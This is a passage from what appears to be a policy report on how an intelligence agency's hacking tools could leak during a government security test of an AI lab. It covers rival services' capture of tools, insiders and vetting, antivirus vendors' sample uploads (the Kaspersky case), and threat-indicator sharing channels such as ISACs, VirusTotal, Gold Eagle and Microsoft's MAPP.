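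Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual program files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. The copied exploit is date-stamped October 2014, and the finished tool May 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, after the American defence company Lockheed Martin reported an attack that used it, probably against a US target. APT31 therefore seems to have had a working zero-day of American origin for more than two years.

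Jian and Bemstour show that using a copy of a tool is much easier than rebuilding it. Buckeye had to understand the flaw in depth to build Bemstour, whereas APT31 made Jian by adapting a program it did not fully understand. Jian also shows that encryption does not always protect a tool. APT31 had encrypted Jian so that it would run only when the operator supplied a password, but Itkin and Cohen obtained the password and decrypted the program.

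Nobody outside the services involved knows how APT31 got the files. Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 could have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, when the Equation Group operated in a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or when APT31 attacked the Equation Group's own servers. They do not say which is most likely. A capture in a third party's network would be a close precedent for a test at a compromised lab, but neither Jian nor Buckeye is a confirmed case of such a capture.

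### One service harvesting another's operation

Intelligence services call intercepting or taking over another service's hacking operation "fourth-party collection". In Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's scheme, a service's own collection is first-party, what its allies share is second-party, and what it gets through organisations such as internet providers is third-party. Their scheme draws on a leaked slide presentation about the practice. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) also refers to documents released by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, and reports that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, declined to comment on Western operations.

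Fourth-party collection can be passive or active. In the passive form, an intelligence service watches data travelling between the victim and the control server, or between the control server and the people who run it. Outsiders cannot observe this, so they can't tell how common it is. In the active form, the service breaks into the control server. It can then record everything the operators do there, copy any tools they have stored for current and future operations, and hide markers in the stolen files to trace those files to the operators' own machines.

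Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, who worked for the Russian security company Kaspersky, had seen signs of the active form. While investigating an espionage group called NetTraveler, Kaspersky obtained a copy of the group's main server and found a backdoor on it. NetTraveler's operators had direct access and did not need one, so another party had probably installed it, but the researchers could not tell who.

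An agency could lose its tools from its own control server as well as from the lab. An intruder who saw the server's address in the lab's traffic could pass it on to colleagues, who would try to break into the server. They would gain little if it only relayed commands, but if it stored exploits for several operations, they might get all of those exploits, including ones the testers had never used in the test.

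The fullest public account of such a theft concerns Turla, a hacking group that the US government attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service. An advisory by the NSA (2019), written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how Turla got into the servers of an Iranian hacking group. Turla took lists of the Iranians' current victims, passwords for their servers and a record of their operators' keystrokes. It also took the code it needed to build its own copies of Neuron, an Iranian implant. Turla must have had the Iranians' encryption keys too, because it could give orders to implants they had installed.

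Turla tried the Iranian tools on machines it had already hacked, then used them against new victims. It also searched for a particular Iranian backdoor in at least 35 countries. According to one log that investigators recovered, Turla checked more than 3,500 internet addresses. The Iranians almost certainly did not know that Turla was using their implants.

Turla later did something similar to a Pakistan-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla had been inside the group's control servers since November 2022. It used that access to take over Storm-0156's implants and install its own on Afghan government computers, including those of the foreign ministry and the intelligence service. In India, it mostly put its tools on servers where Storm-0156 kept stolen military and defence documents, rather than on the victims' machines.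 Microsoft says Turla had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists earlier cases, including a 2022 attempt to exploit a Kazakhstan-based group's backdoor.

Turla also intercepts network traffic. CyberScoop's *Russia-affiliated Secret Blizzard conducting ongoing espionage against embassies in Moscow* reports that it has spied on foreign diplomats there since at least 2024 by gaining access to Russian internet providers' networks. An intelligence service can do this most easily in its own country, and it would be much harder around a lab in California.

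Turla's record shows that at least one major service looks for other groups' operations and knows how to exploit them. Such a service might not be able to do the same to the NSA, since Iranian and Pakistani hackers are probably easier victims. None of these thefts took place during an authorised test.

Fourth-party collection is also risky for the thief. Microsoft notes that if the original attackers are careless, their tools may set off alerts that expose Turla as well. An intruder at a lab would face the same danger, because if the lab detected the test, investigators might find the intruder too. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe a computer in the Middle East that carried the implants of six espionage groups at once. An investigation of that computer led to the first discovery of the Equation Group. A cautious intruder might therefore prefer to do nothing and give up the chance to capture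 the agency's tools. But an intruder who was already recording traffic continuously would capture the test without any further action.

### What employees would learn about a test

An employee could give away a test even if no intruder were in the network, since some employees have to know about it. A senior executive must give permission, and a lawyer must check the agreement, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. At least one security manager must be able to stop the team if it endangers a training run. Testers try to tell as few people as possible because each one adds to the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each person had an independent 1% chance of telling a rival service, a secret shared by five people would have about a 5% chance of leaking, and one shared by fifty would have about a 40% chance.

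The authorisation papers would probably list the systems the team may attack, those it must avoid, the time of the test and an emergency contact. They might also list the internet addresses the attacks will come from, so that the company can tell the testers from a real intruder. The papers would contain no code, but a rival who read them would know when and where to record. A rival with both an informer and an intruder could therefore plan the capture in advance.

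The findings report would reveal more, because the company needs to know how the team got in. If the team used a zero-day, describing it in the report would let the company protect itself, but the agency would have to trust everyone who reads the description. Omitting it would leave the company exposed to any other intelligence service that has found the same flaw. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results, but this would keep them from readers without clearances, who could include the engineers who have to make the repairs.

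Secrecy before and during the test causes a different problem, because security staff who do not know about the test may conclude that a foreign state has broken in. They might shut down a training run, call the FBI, hire outside investigators and warn other companies. Each of these steps could show traces of the agency's tools to more people. Someone who knows about the test could call off the investigation, but doing so without giving a reason would suggest to the staff that a test was under way. A manager who knows about the test could make the more dangerous mistake of assuming that signs of a real intruder come from the agency's team and telling the staff to ignore them. To avoid this, the manager must be able to ask the team quickly whether a particular action was theirs, and so has to learn some details of what the team is doing.

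No public case involves an employee who revealed a government test of an AI lab. The closest well-documented case at a leading AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and computing systems to a personal online account. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His case involved commercial secrets rather than hacking tools, but he copied the documents using an employee's ordinary access, and an informer could copy a findings report in much the same way.

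### Vetting, clearances and nationality

Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs vet staff in proportion to their access. Their draft standard sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights. Everyone would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company would also interview employees and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the highest level would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people at the highest level would have to be present whenever anyone was in the most sensitive areas.

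These levels depend on access to models and critical systems, not on knowledge of a security test, so a lawyer who had read the authorisation papers might be assigned a low level. To protect a test, a lab would have to separately vet the people who know about it.

The draft acknowledges that private vetting has limits, since a company cannot search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has approached an applicant. It leaves open whether labs can reach SL5 without government help. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that security agencies may offer AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

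The NSA may go further in cryptography. A Reuters report of December 2026, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says the agency is considering requiring government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work in the field. It also wants to see significant findings first. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials fear China could steal this work from the labs. Reuters' two anonymous sources did not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them, and the report does not discuss security tests. If the plan went ahead, however, labs would employ more people with clearances, and an agency could more easily brief some of them about a test.

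Officials have also considered the cruder approach of excluding foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. Just Security cites a report that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models at US labs.

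Nationality is a poor guide to who would betray a test. Just Security cites a figure that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a ban based on nationality would remove many people to catch very few spies. It would also miss every citizen who sells secrets for money or leaks them on principle. Snowden, whose documents helped make fourth-party collection public, was an American with a security clearance. Ding is a Chinese citizen, but his conviction is not evidence of how often other Chinese citizens spy.

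Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct. Under existing US rules on military technology, for example, companies can screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business ties there. This is a better test than citizenship because it concerns the ways a foreign service might reach or pressure someone. But it is not neutral in practice. An engineer who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, and a careless reviewer could use that criterion to effectively ban Chinese staff.

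California law complicates vetting lab employees. When an outside firm investigates an employee, the employer must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they would have to show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee who lost access because of a secret file would have little chance to correct a mistake in it.

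## How the lab's detection software and its vendors could record the tools

The lab's endpoint detection software, which records activity on each computer and reports suspicious behaviour, can capture an agency's tools even if the lab has no foreign intruder or informer. The software sends much of what it records to its vendor, whose analysts look for attacks on customers. Unless someone tells them about the test, they have no reason to treat the agency's implant differently from a criminal's.

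### From one unfamiliar file to a detection signature

Suppose the test team installs a new implant on an engineer's laptop at a lab that uses Microsoft Defender. Defender first checks the file on the laptop itself, using machine-learning models and rules about suspicious behaviour. If the result is unclear, it sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, which often classifies the file within milliseconds. Microsoft says the description can include the file's fingerprints, the program that launched it, the internet addresses it contacted and the changes it made to the system.

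If the description is not enough to judge whether a file is malicious, the cloud service can request the file itself. By default, Defender sends "safe" samples without asking the user. Microsoft uses "safe" for file types that rarely contain personal information, such as .exe and .dll files, the usual forms of a Windows program. An implant saved to disk would therefore normally count as safe, even if its code is secret.

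Microsoft can then scan the sample, run it in isolation to see what it does, and put it through further automated analysis. If the file turns out to be malicious, Microsoft can protect other customers against it. Microsoft says its cloud service can deliver this protection in seconds, while ordinary updates containing new detection signatures can take hours to prepare and deliver.

Human analysts may also examine the file. *prevention_policy_windows*, a settings guide from CrowdStrike, another large vendor, describes an option to block programs that the company's intelligence analysts have classified as malicious. An analyst can do more damage to an agency than an automated verdict on one file, because an analyst who notices that the file resembles earlier malware can write a signature for the whole family.

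Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) described cloud queries as relatively rare and requests for file samples as rarer still. That description is nine years old and covers all the files on ordinary computers, nearly all of them harmless and familiar. An implant nobody has seen before is more likely to prompt a request, though a skilled agency would try to make its implant look unremarkable. This is not always easy. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does alleged NSA hack of Kaspersky signal new front in cyberwar?*, GCHQ wrote in a 2008 warrant request that products such as Kaspersky's antivirus software continued to "pose a challenge" to its hacking.

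The vendor can also learn about a tool without receiving a copy. Microsoft's business product collects the names and fingerprints of files, the programs running and the network connections on each computer, and Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days. An implant that runs only in memory leaves no file to upload, but the records may still show which program it ran inside and which server it contacted. CrowdStrike also offers a setting that scans memory for signs of an attack.

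### What a customer can switch off

A lab can set Defender not to send samples, but the software will still send descriptions of whatever it detects. An automated investigation may also retrieve suspicious files from a computer, and the lab's security staff can request a file through Microsoft's management website. Each of these functions has its own setting, so an administrator who changes only the best-known one may wrongly believe that no files can leave.

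CrowdStrike's customers have separate settings for uploading all unknown programs, only unknown programs connected with a detection, and suspicious files for deeper analysis. Configuration documentation from Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud systems, also lists the two settings for unknown programs on Linux, which most AI training runs on. Customers can exclude files from detection and upload, but the software still logs the activity of files excluded from detection to CrowdStrike's cloud, according to SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions*.

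A US Defense Department configuration rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to only send safe samples* (2022), has the department's unclassified systems send "safe" samples to Microsoft automatically. The rule does not apply to other systems. This division is sensible as long as secret programs stay off unclassified computers, but a test at an AI lab would put an agency's secret programs on a commercial network.

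### Searching old records for a new tool

Once a vendor recognises a tool, it can look for earlier uses of it. If its analysts found the agency's implant at the lab and learned that it contacts its control server in an unusual pattern, they could search other customers' records for the same pattern. They might find that the implant had run unnoticed for months at a foreign telecommunications company. The agency would then lose that operation because of the vendor's ordinary work for its customers.

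CrowdStrike has automated part of this. Its "retrospective detections" setting creates alerts for earlier behaviour, within a set period, based on programs that have since been tagged. How far back a vendor can look depends on what it keeps. Microsoft's customers can query their detailed records for only the last 30 of the 180 days. Trend Micro keeps alerts for 180 days and raw forensic packages for 360, and sells longer storage for some kinds of data. Records of past detections can last much longer. In October 2017 Kaspersky searched its detection records back to June 2014 and quickly found what it was looking for.

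Kaspersky's February 2015 report on the NSA-linked Equation Group had already shown how much of an agency's work a vendor can uncover. The group had been active since 2001 and had infected about 500 systems in at least 42 countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*. Its targets included government and military institutions, and the infected computers were in countries such as Iran, Russia and China. *Revelation of Secret Spyware Could Hamper US Espionage Efforts* (Buel, 2015) reported that intelligence analysts thought the exposure could hurt American espionage.

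An American vendor would probably find less, because it is unlikely to have many customers in Russian or Chinese ministries. But its signatures go to customers in many countries, and anyone who obtains one can study it. Kaspersky says its competitors and hacking-tool companies regularly take its signatures apart. A rival service could do the same with an American vendor's signature and then search its own government's computers, even if the vendor never shared the sample.

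### The Kaspersky case

The best-known case of security software collecting an agency's tools began on a home computer in 2014. The computer's owner was an NSA employee, though early reports, such as DW's *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017), called him a contractor. The News International's *Ex-NSA hacker sentenced to jail over alleged Kaspersky leak* identifies him as Nghia Pho. He had developed software for the NSA's hacking unit since 2006 and took secret material home between 2010 and March 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. A judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison. The department's announcement does not mention Kaspersky.

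Kaspersky had been investigating the Equation Group since March 2014 and had written signatures to find its malware. Some were experimental and produced many false alarms, including one that matched almost 1.5 million times in September 2014. That month, other signatures began to match files on a computer in the Baltimore area. According to Kaspersky's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* (2017), the machine ran a home version of the company's product with cloud reporting and automatic submission of new malware switched on.

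Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's fullest account. Kaspersky's software detected 37 different files on the computer. One was a compressed archive, which the software uploaded whole because some of the programs inside matched its signatures. An analyst who opened the archive found malware, what appeared to be its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered staff to delete the archive. The company kept the individual malware programs that its signatures had matched. By its own account, the Russian company still had working NSA-linked programs three years later and had obtained them without hacking anyone.

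Kaspersky found no sign that the archive had left its network, and it pointed to another way someone could have stolen the files. In October 2014 the computer's owner installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, apparently after turning off the antivirus software. Whoever controlled the backdoor might have taken the files from the computer. This explanation is convenient for Kaspersky, but it is technically plausible, and the company's records show 121 other alerts on the same computer over two months.

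American officials gave a different account. According to *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a *New York Times* report carried by the Anchorage Daily News, Israeli intelligence broke into Kaspersky's network in 2014. From there, Israeli officers watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The hackers sent what they found to Russian intelligence. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other evidence, and in September 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the software. Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* notes that the *Washington Post* also reported the Israeli operation.

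Both sides accept that Kaspersky's software found secret American material on a home computer. They disagree about whether Russian intelligence obtained it through Kaspersky, and if so, whether the company helped. The *Times* relied on anonymous current and former officials, and nobody has published the screenshots. Technical experts told the newspaper that Russian hackers could in theory have used Kaspersky's software without the company's knowledge. The first press reports put the theft in 2015, but Kaspersky found only the 2014 incident and thinks the sources confused the years.

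Kaspersky says it searched its signatures for classification markings and found none. It did find a 2015 signature that looked for words such as "secret". An analyst had written it to detect an unrelated espionage program that searched for files with such names. The company suggests that an intruder watching the analyst's screen could have misunderstood the signature's purpose. That might explain a screenshot of a search for "secret", but not a search for the code names of American programmes. Outsiders cannot fully check the records behind Kaspersky's account, and the company's staff deleted the archive at the centre of the dispute.

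The NSA did not settle these questions in public, but it still had to give up some of its work. In a letter to the judge who sentenced Pho, the agency's director, Michael Rogers, wrote that once the government loses control of secret material, it must often treat the material as compromised (NSA, 2018). He said the agency had to abandon "certain important initiatives" because Pho had left so many collection tools unprotected, including on devices connected to the internet. He did not mention Kaspersky or say that a rival had the tools. If an agency learned that a vendor had a copy of its implant, it might therefore have to retire the implant even without evidence that a foreign service had seen it.

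### How a lab's system differs from a home computer

Pho's computer was an unusually risky place for secret software. It held source code and documents as well as finished programs, while a test team would bring only the programs it needed. Its antivirus software came from Kaspersky, a company under Russian jurisdiction; an American lab would probably use an American vendor. Kaspersky also already had signatures for some of the NSA's malware. A new implant would have no signature, so the lab's software would have to flag it for some other reason.

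In other respects, a lab's system is more likely than home software to expose a tool. Home users often ignore alerts, but a lab employs people to investigate them. A managed system also collects records from thousands of computers in one place, making it easier to trace an intruder from one machine to the next. Its administrators can control uploading, as home users often can, but they have reasons to leave it on. Home software does not always share more, either. CrowdStrike switches off file uploads in the version that companies can give employees for their personal computers, according to its *Falcon Prevent for Home Use FAQ*.

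### How vendor data could reach a rival service

The agency loses the most if a vendor receives its implant and a rival foreign service then gets the sample or the analysts' notes from that vendor.

The foreign service could break into the vendor. The clearest example is Israel's reported break-in at Kaspersky. Kaspersky confirmed in June 2015 that intruders had been inside its network for months, though it did not name Israel. It said they seemed most interested in its research on state hacking, including its work on the Equation Group. The intrusion began in the same year that Kaspersky received the archive from Pho's computer, so Israel may have been able to see the files whether or not Russia got them.

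An intelligence service can also intercept samples on their way to a vendor, and the NSA appears to have done so. A leaked 2010 presentation describes Project CAMBERDADA, in which the agency monitored email to foreign antivirus companies for news of malware. AppleInsider's *Documents show NSA, GCHQ launched attacks against anti-virus software makers* reports that the presentation named 23 companies besides Kaspersky, and that the NSA had a group that could reuse the malware it found. Virus Bulletin's *NSA, GCHQ found to target anti-virus products* (2015) also reports that the agencies looked for samples submitted to vendors. Interception would now be harder because modern products normally encrypt their uploads, but the NSA's rivals have probably considered it too.

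An employee of the vendor could give a customer's malware samples to a foreign service, though there is no well-documented public case of this. The *Times* report raised the possibility that Russian officers had infiltrated Kaspersky but offered no evidence that they had. Vendors can make such theft harder by limiting who handles samples. Kaspersky, for example, says one group writes signatures and another reviews them. This would help against an analyst who wanted to collect the wrong files, but not against one who copied a file the company had collected properly.

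A government could also force a vendor to hand over samples. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned Kaspersky's sales to Americans, partly because Russian law obliges the company to help the Federal Security Service. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with the service's requests. However, no public record shows Russia using this power to force Kaspersky to surrender an American customer's samples.

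Compulsion is less of a concern with an American vendor, although the vendor may have staff or servers abroad. Microsoft says its business product runs in data centres in the United States, the European Union, Britain, Australia, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates. None of these is an obvious place for Russia or China to demand records. But who can log in to a server matters more than where it is. Kaspersky was already processing North American threat data in Switzerland when the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that employees in Russia could access the company's systems.

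### What contracts and local storage protect

Security vendors have strong reasons to protect sensitive data, since few companies would let a careless vendor monitor all their computers. Microsoft treats file samples as the customer's data and follows the customer's choices about where and how long to store them. CrowdStrike promises not to share its customers' confidential information with outsiders, except contractors and others who need it and accept similar restrictions.

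These promises protect the lab better than they protect the agency. SentinelOne, another vendor, defines detected threats and records of system behaviour as "System Data", which it owns and excludes from the customer's confidential information. CrowdStrike's terms likewise give it ownership of information about attackers that its consultants develop while working for a customer. A CrowdStrike clause in Law Insider's *Falcon Platform Sample Clauses* excludes "Threat Actor Data" from the customer's confidential information and lets the company use data from one customer's computers to warn others if it does not identify the first. Under such terms, CrowdStrike could keep the lab's name secret while telling its other customers how to recognise the agency's implant.

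Even Microsoft, which promises not to share customer data with other customers, reserved the right in a 2024 version of its privacy page to share threat intelligence derived from that data, though it said the intelligence would contain nothing specific to the customer. These terms are reasonable because a vendor that couldn't learn from an attack on one company would be much worse at protecting the next. A lab could try to negotiate an exception, but asking a vendor not to share information about a future attacker's tools would suggest that the lab expected an attack. An exception also wouldn't stop a foreign service that had already broken into the vendor.

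Keeping the records inside the lab would give the agency more protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a 2015 Kaspersky paper about a version of Kaspersky's cloud service that runs within a company's own infrastructure. If the lab used such a system and switched off every upload, the vendor might receive nothing during a test. However, an intruder in the lab could still read the local records, and the lab would lose some of the protection that comes from comparing its files with other customers' files. Files could also still reach the vendor through staff, since an analyst who does not know about the test and finds an implant that nobody can identify may well email the vendor a copy and ask for help.

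## How shared indicators spread the ability to detect the tools

Analysts at the lab who haven't been told about the test might find the test team's implant on the server that employees use to connect from home. If the implant matched nothing in their vendor's records and its operators were moving towards the model weights, the analysts would suspect a foreign state. A state that has attacked one lab has probably attacked others, so the analysts would have good reason to warn other labs.

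The warning will consist mainly of indicators, the traces that let other organisations look for the same intruder. Once these leave the lab, neither the lab nor the agency can control who receives them. The damage to the agency depends on which indicators the analysts share and how widely those indicators spread.

### What each kind of indicator gives away

*The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has once defenders know them. File fingerprints are at the bottom, because the slightest change to a file gives it a new fingerprint. Server addresses and domain names take a little more work to replace. The attacker's tools are near the top, and the attacker's habits are at the top, because changing them means people have to relearn how they work. The table applies this ranking to an agency's tools and gives rough lifetimes,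 which vary a lot between operations.

| Indicator | What the agency must do to escape it | How long it can detect new operations |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Rebuild the file with any small change | Until the next rebuild, perhaps only hours |
| Server address or domain name | Rent or register another | Days to months |
| Similarities in code | Rewrite parts of the implant | Often years |
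| Patterns of behaviour | Redesign the tool or retrain its operators | Often years |

Code similarities last because programmers reuse their work. A rule based on arbitrary values like those that linked Jian to an American exploit can find versions of a tool that the lab's analysts have never seen. A behavioural rule can find even a completely rewritten implant if its operators still use it in the same way. But behavioural rules also match the work of innocent administrators, so they are less useful to a defender who cannot investigate many false alarms.

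Fingerprints and addresses have short lifetimes, but they can still expose past operations because everyone who receives them can search old records for them, as a vendor can. Renting a new server would protect only later operations. An agency can avoid this problem by changing such details for every target, as ProjectSauron's developers did, so that only the code and the behaviour connect its operations.

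A zero-day doesn't fit the ranking well. If the analysts work out which flaw the team used, they can report it to the software's maker, whose patch will eventually make the exploit useless against everyone who installs the patch. The agency then has to find another flaw rather than just rebuild a file.

### Where a warning travels

Analysts usually mark a warning with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Red information is for the individual recipients only. Recipients may share amber information within their organisation and with clients who need to know, though a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. They may share green information within their professional community and clear information with anyone.

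The labels depend on good faith, and even a recipient who follows the rules can spread an amber warning widely. A security company may have thousands of clients, and many of them could argue that they need to know about a state attacker. The labels also don't help if a rival intelligence service is reading a recipient's email, as the BRICKSTORM operators did at several technology companies.

The lab's closest peers would probably hear first. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. An attempt to steal model weights plausibly counts as a threat. The forum has few members, but Google and Microsoft protect many customers and could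 turn a private warning into a detection signature.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which lets companies in one industry exchange warnings, has a wider membership. Members usually share warnings under the traffic-light labels, and the information technology industry has had an ISAC for more than two decades. Many members would receive the indicators on the same day, and each would load them into its own security systems. The test team might notice that companies it had never attacked were blocking its control server.

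Government feeds spread indicators even more widely. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which distributes indicators in a form that computers can act on automatically. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created the framework for the service, calls for real-time distribution to several federal departments, including the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The NSA might therefore learn from the feed that the lab had found its implant, but other recipients would get the indicator at almost the same time, so the NSA would have little chance to remove it first.

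In practice, the feed may carry few indicators. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also describes the service as a chronic underperformer. The companies' own exchanges pose a greater risk to an agency's tools because they are faster and contain more context.

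Public malware repositories hold the most complete evidence because people upload whole files to them. The best known is VirusTotal, a Google service that checks a file against dozens of security products. It shares uploaded files with security companies, and its paying customers can search the collection and download samples. Careful analysts search for a file's fingerprint instead of uploading the file, but analysts short of time may skip this step. In January 2018 CyberScoop reported that the industrial company Schneider Electric had mistakenly uploaded a central file of Triton, malware that had attacked safety equipment at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The file disappeared from VirusTotal within about a day, but by then others had copied and reposted it.

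A rival could also upload a captured tool to a repository deliberately. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has uploaded samples of foreign governments' malware to VirusTotal so that security companies can detect them. A foreign service that captured an American implant during a test could do the same. It would lose the chance to use the implant in secret, but it would damage every agency operation that still relied on the implant.

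Each of these routes ends at a security product. A single vendor can write a signature from its own customer's data, but sharing lets many vendors do so at once, including some in countries where the agency operates. The agency would then find its implant failing in several places and might not know that the lab was the cause.

### The sharing system in late 2026

AI labs still lack their own centre for sharing threat intelligence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Department of Homeland Security, the NIST centre CAISI and the national cyber director's office to set up an AI-ISAC to share intelligence about threats to AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described its progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development,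 CISA official says* (2026). The centre has not publicly launched. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argued for using the existing bodies in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which also suits its interest in remaining the place where technology companies share information.

In the same paper, Banerjee and Aarne propose sending intelligence teams into the labs and creating an AI-ISAC, a centre through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Each proposal makes sense separately, but together they would let one lab's discovery of an agency implant quickly reach all the others. The centre could also make the problem easier to manage by giving the agency a single point of contact.

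CISA is not in a strong position to build it. By June 2026, the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. It is also missing from the White House's AI task force, which could hinder the group's work with infrastructure operators, according to experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Nor is AI one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that designation would bring benefits such as tailored, real-time threat intelligence. That status would also give the labs more reason to report intrusions to the government and more channels for doing so.

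In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created by the June 2026 executive order, and said that it had begun taking in vulnerabilities. The order limits Gold Eagle to software flaws and their fixes, so it is not a channel for intrusion warnings. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should still report an active intrusion through the existing channels.

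The lab would therefore not send Gold Eagle the implant's fingerprint or the control server's address, but it might send the zero-day. Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University where researchers and companies coordinate fixes. The order also gives the NSA's director a consulting role in forming the clearinghouse. If the NSA had run the test, it might see the flaw behind its own exploit submitted for repair. It would then have to allow the repair or give a reason for objecting that did not reveal the exploit was its own.

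At the end of July, the government had not explained what confidentiality rules would cover submissions to Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Officials also had not named the AI developers taking part, though they said that makers of open-source models were included, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

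The legal protection for sharing indicators is close to lapsing. The 2015 law shields companies from liability when they share indicators in the ways it specifies, and offers antitrust protection and confidentiality. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between renewing it briefly and letting it lapse. A law of 2 September 2026 moved the end date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

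The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the information-sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long extension to include limits on CISA, whose past work he regards as a threat to free speech. Thirty-five business groups and the administration's senior cyber officials want the extension.

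A lapse would unintentionally give the agency's tools a little protection, because the lab's lawyers would probably want to review a warning before it went out. It is uncertain how much the review would delay the warning. The Internet Governance Project calls the worry about antitrust law a myth, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long said that legitimate sharing of technical threat data does not violate it. Fear of lawsuits and regulators is harder to dismiss, and in November the White House task force discussed how to let infrastructure operators report attacks without that fear.

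### Microsoft's early-warning programme

A dispute over Microsoft's SharePoint software shows how a channel meant for defenders might help attackers. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), the company gives selected security vendors technical details of flaws shortly before it releases the fixes, so that the vendors can have detection signatures ready when attackers begin studying the fixes to learn how the flaws work.

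At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws the day before. The fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft issued emergency updates later that month. It attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group it believed was based in China. The Dutch firm Eye Security counted about 400 compromised systems.

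Bloomberg reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which ran the contest, said that Microsoft had notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and he thought a leak was the most likely explanation. The timing fits a leak from a member but does not prove one, because the attackers might have found the flaws themselves or learned of them elsewhere. Trend Micro and Microsoft's own engineers also had the details.

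In August Microsoft stopped giving advance samples of attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, as China has since 2021. These members would instead receive a written description when the fix came out. The change shows that Microsoft considered the risk serious, but the company did not publish a finding that a member had leaked the SharePoint flaws. Its clearest confirmed case dates from 2012, when it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement over a flaw in Windows.

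An agency's zero-day could spread the same way. If the lab reported the flaw to Microsoft, MAPP members might receive its details before most of the world had a fix. A member working for a rival service could then use the flaw against other organisations for a few days, and for much longer against those slow to update.

### Protecting the tools without suppressing a real warning

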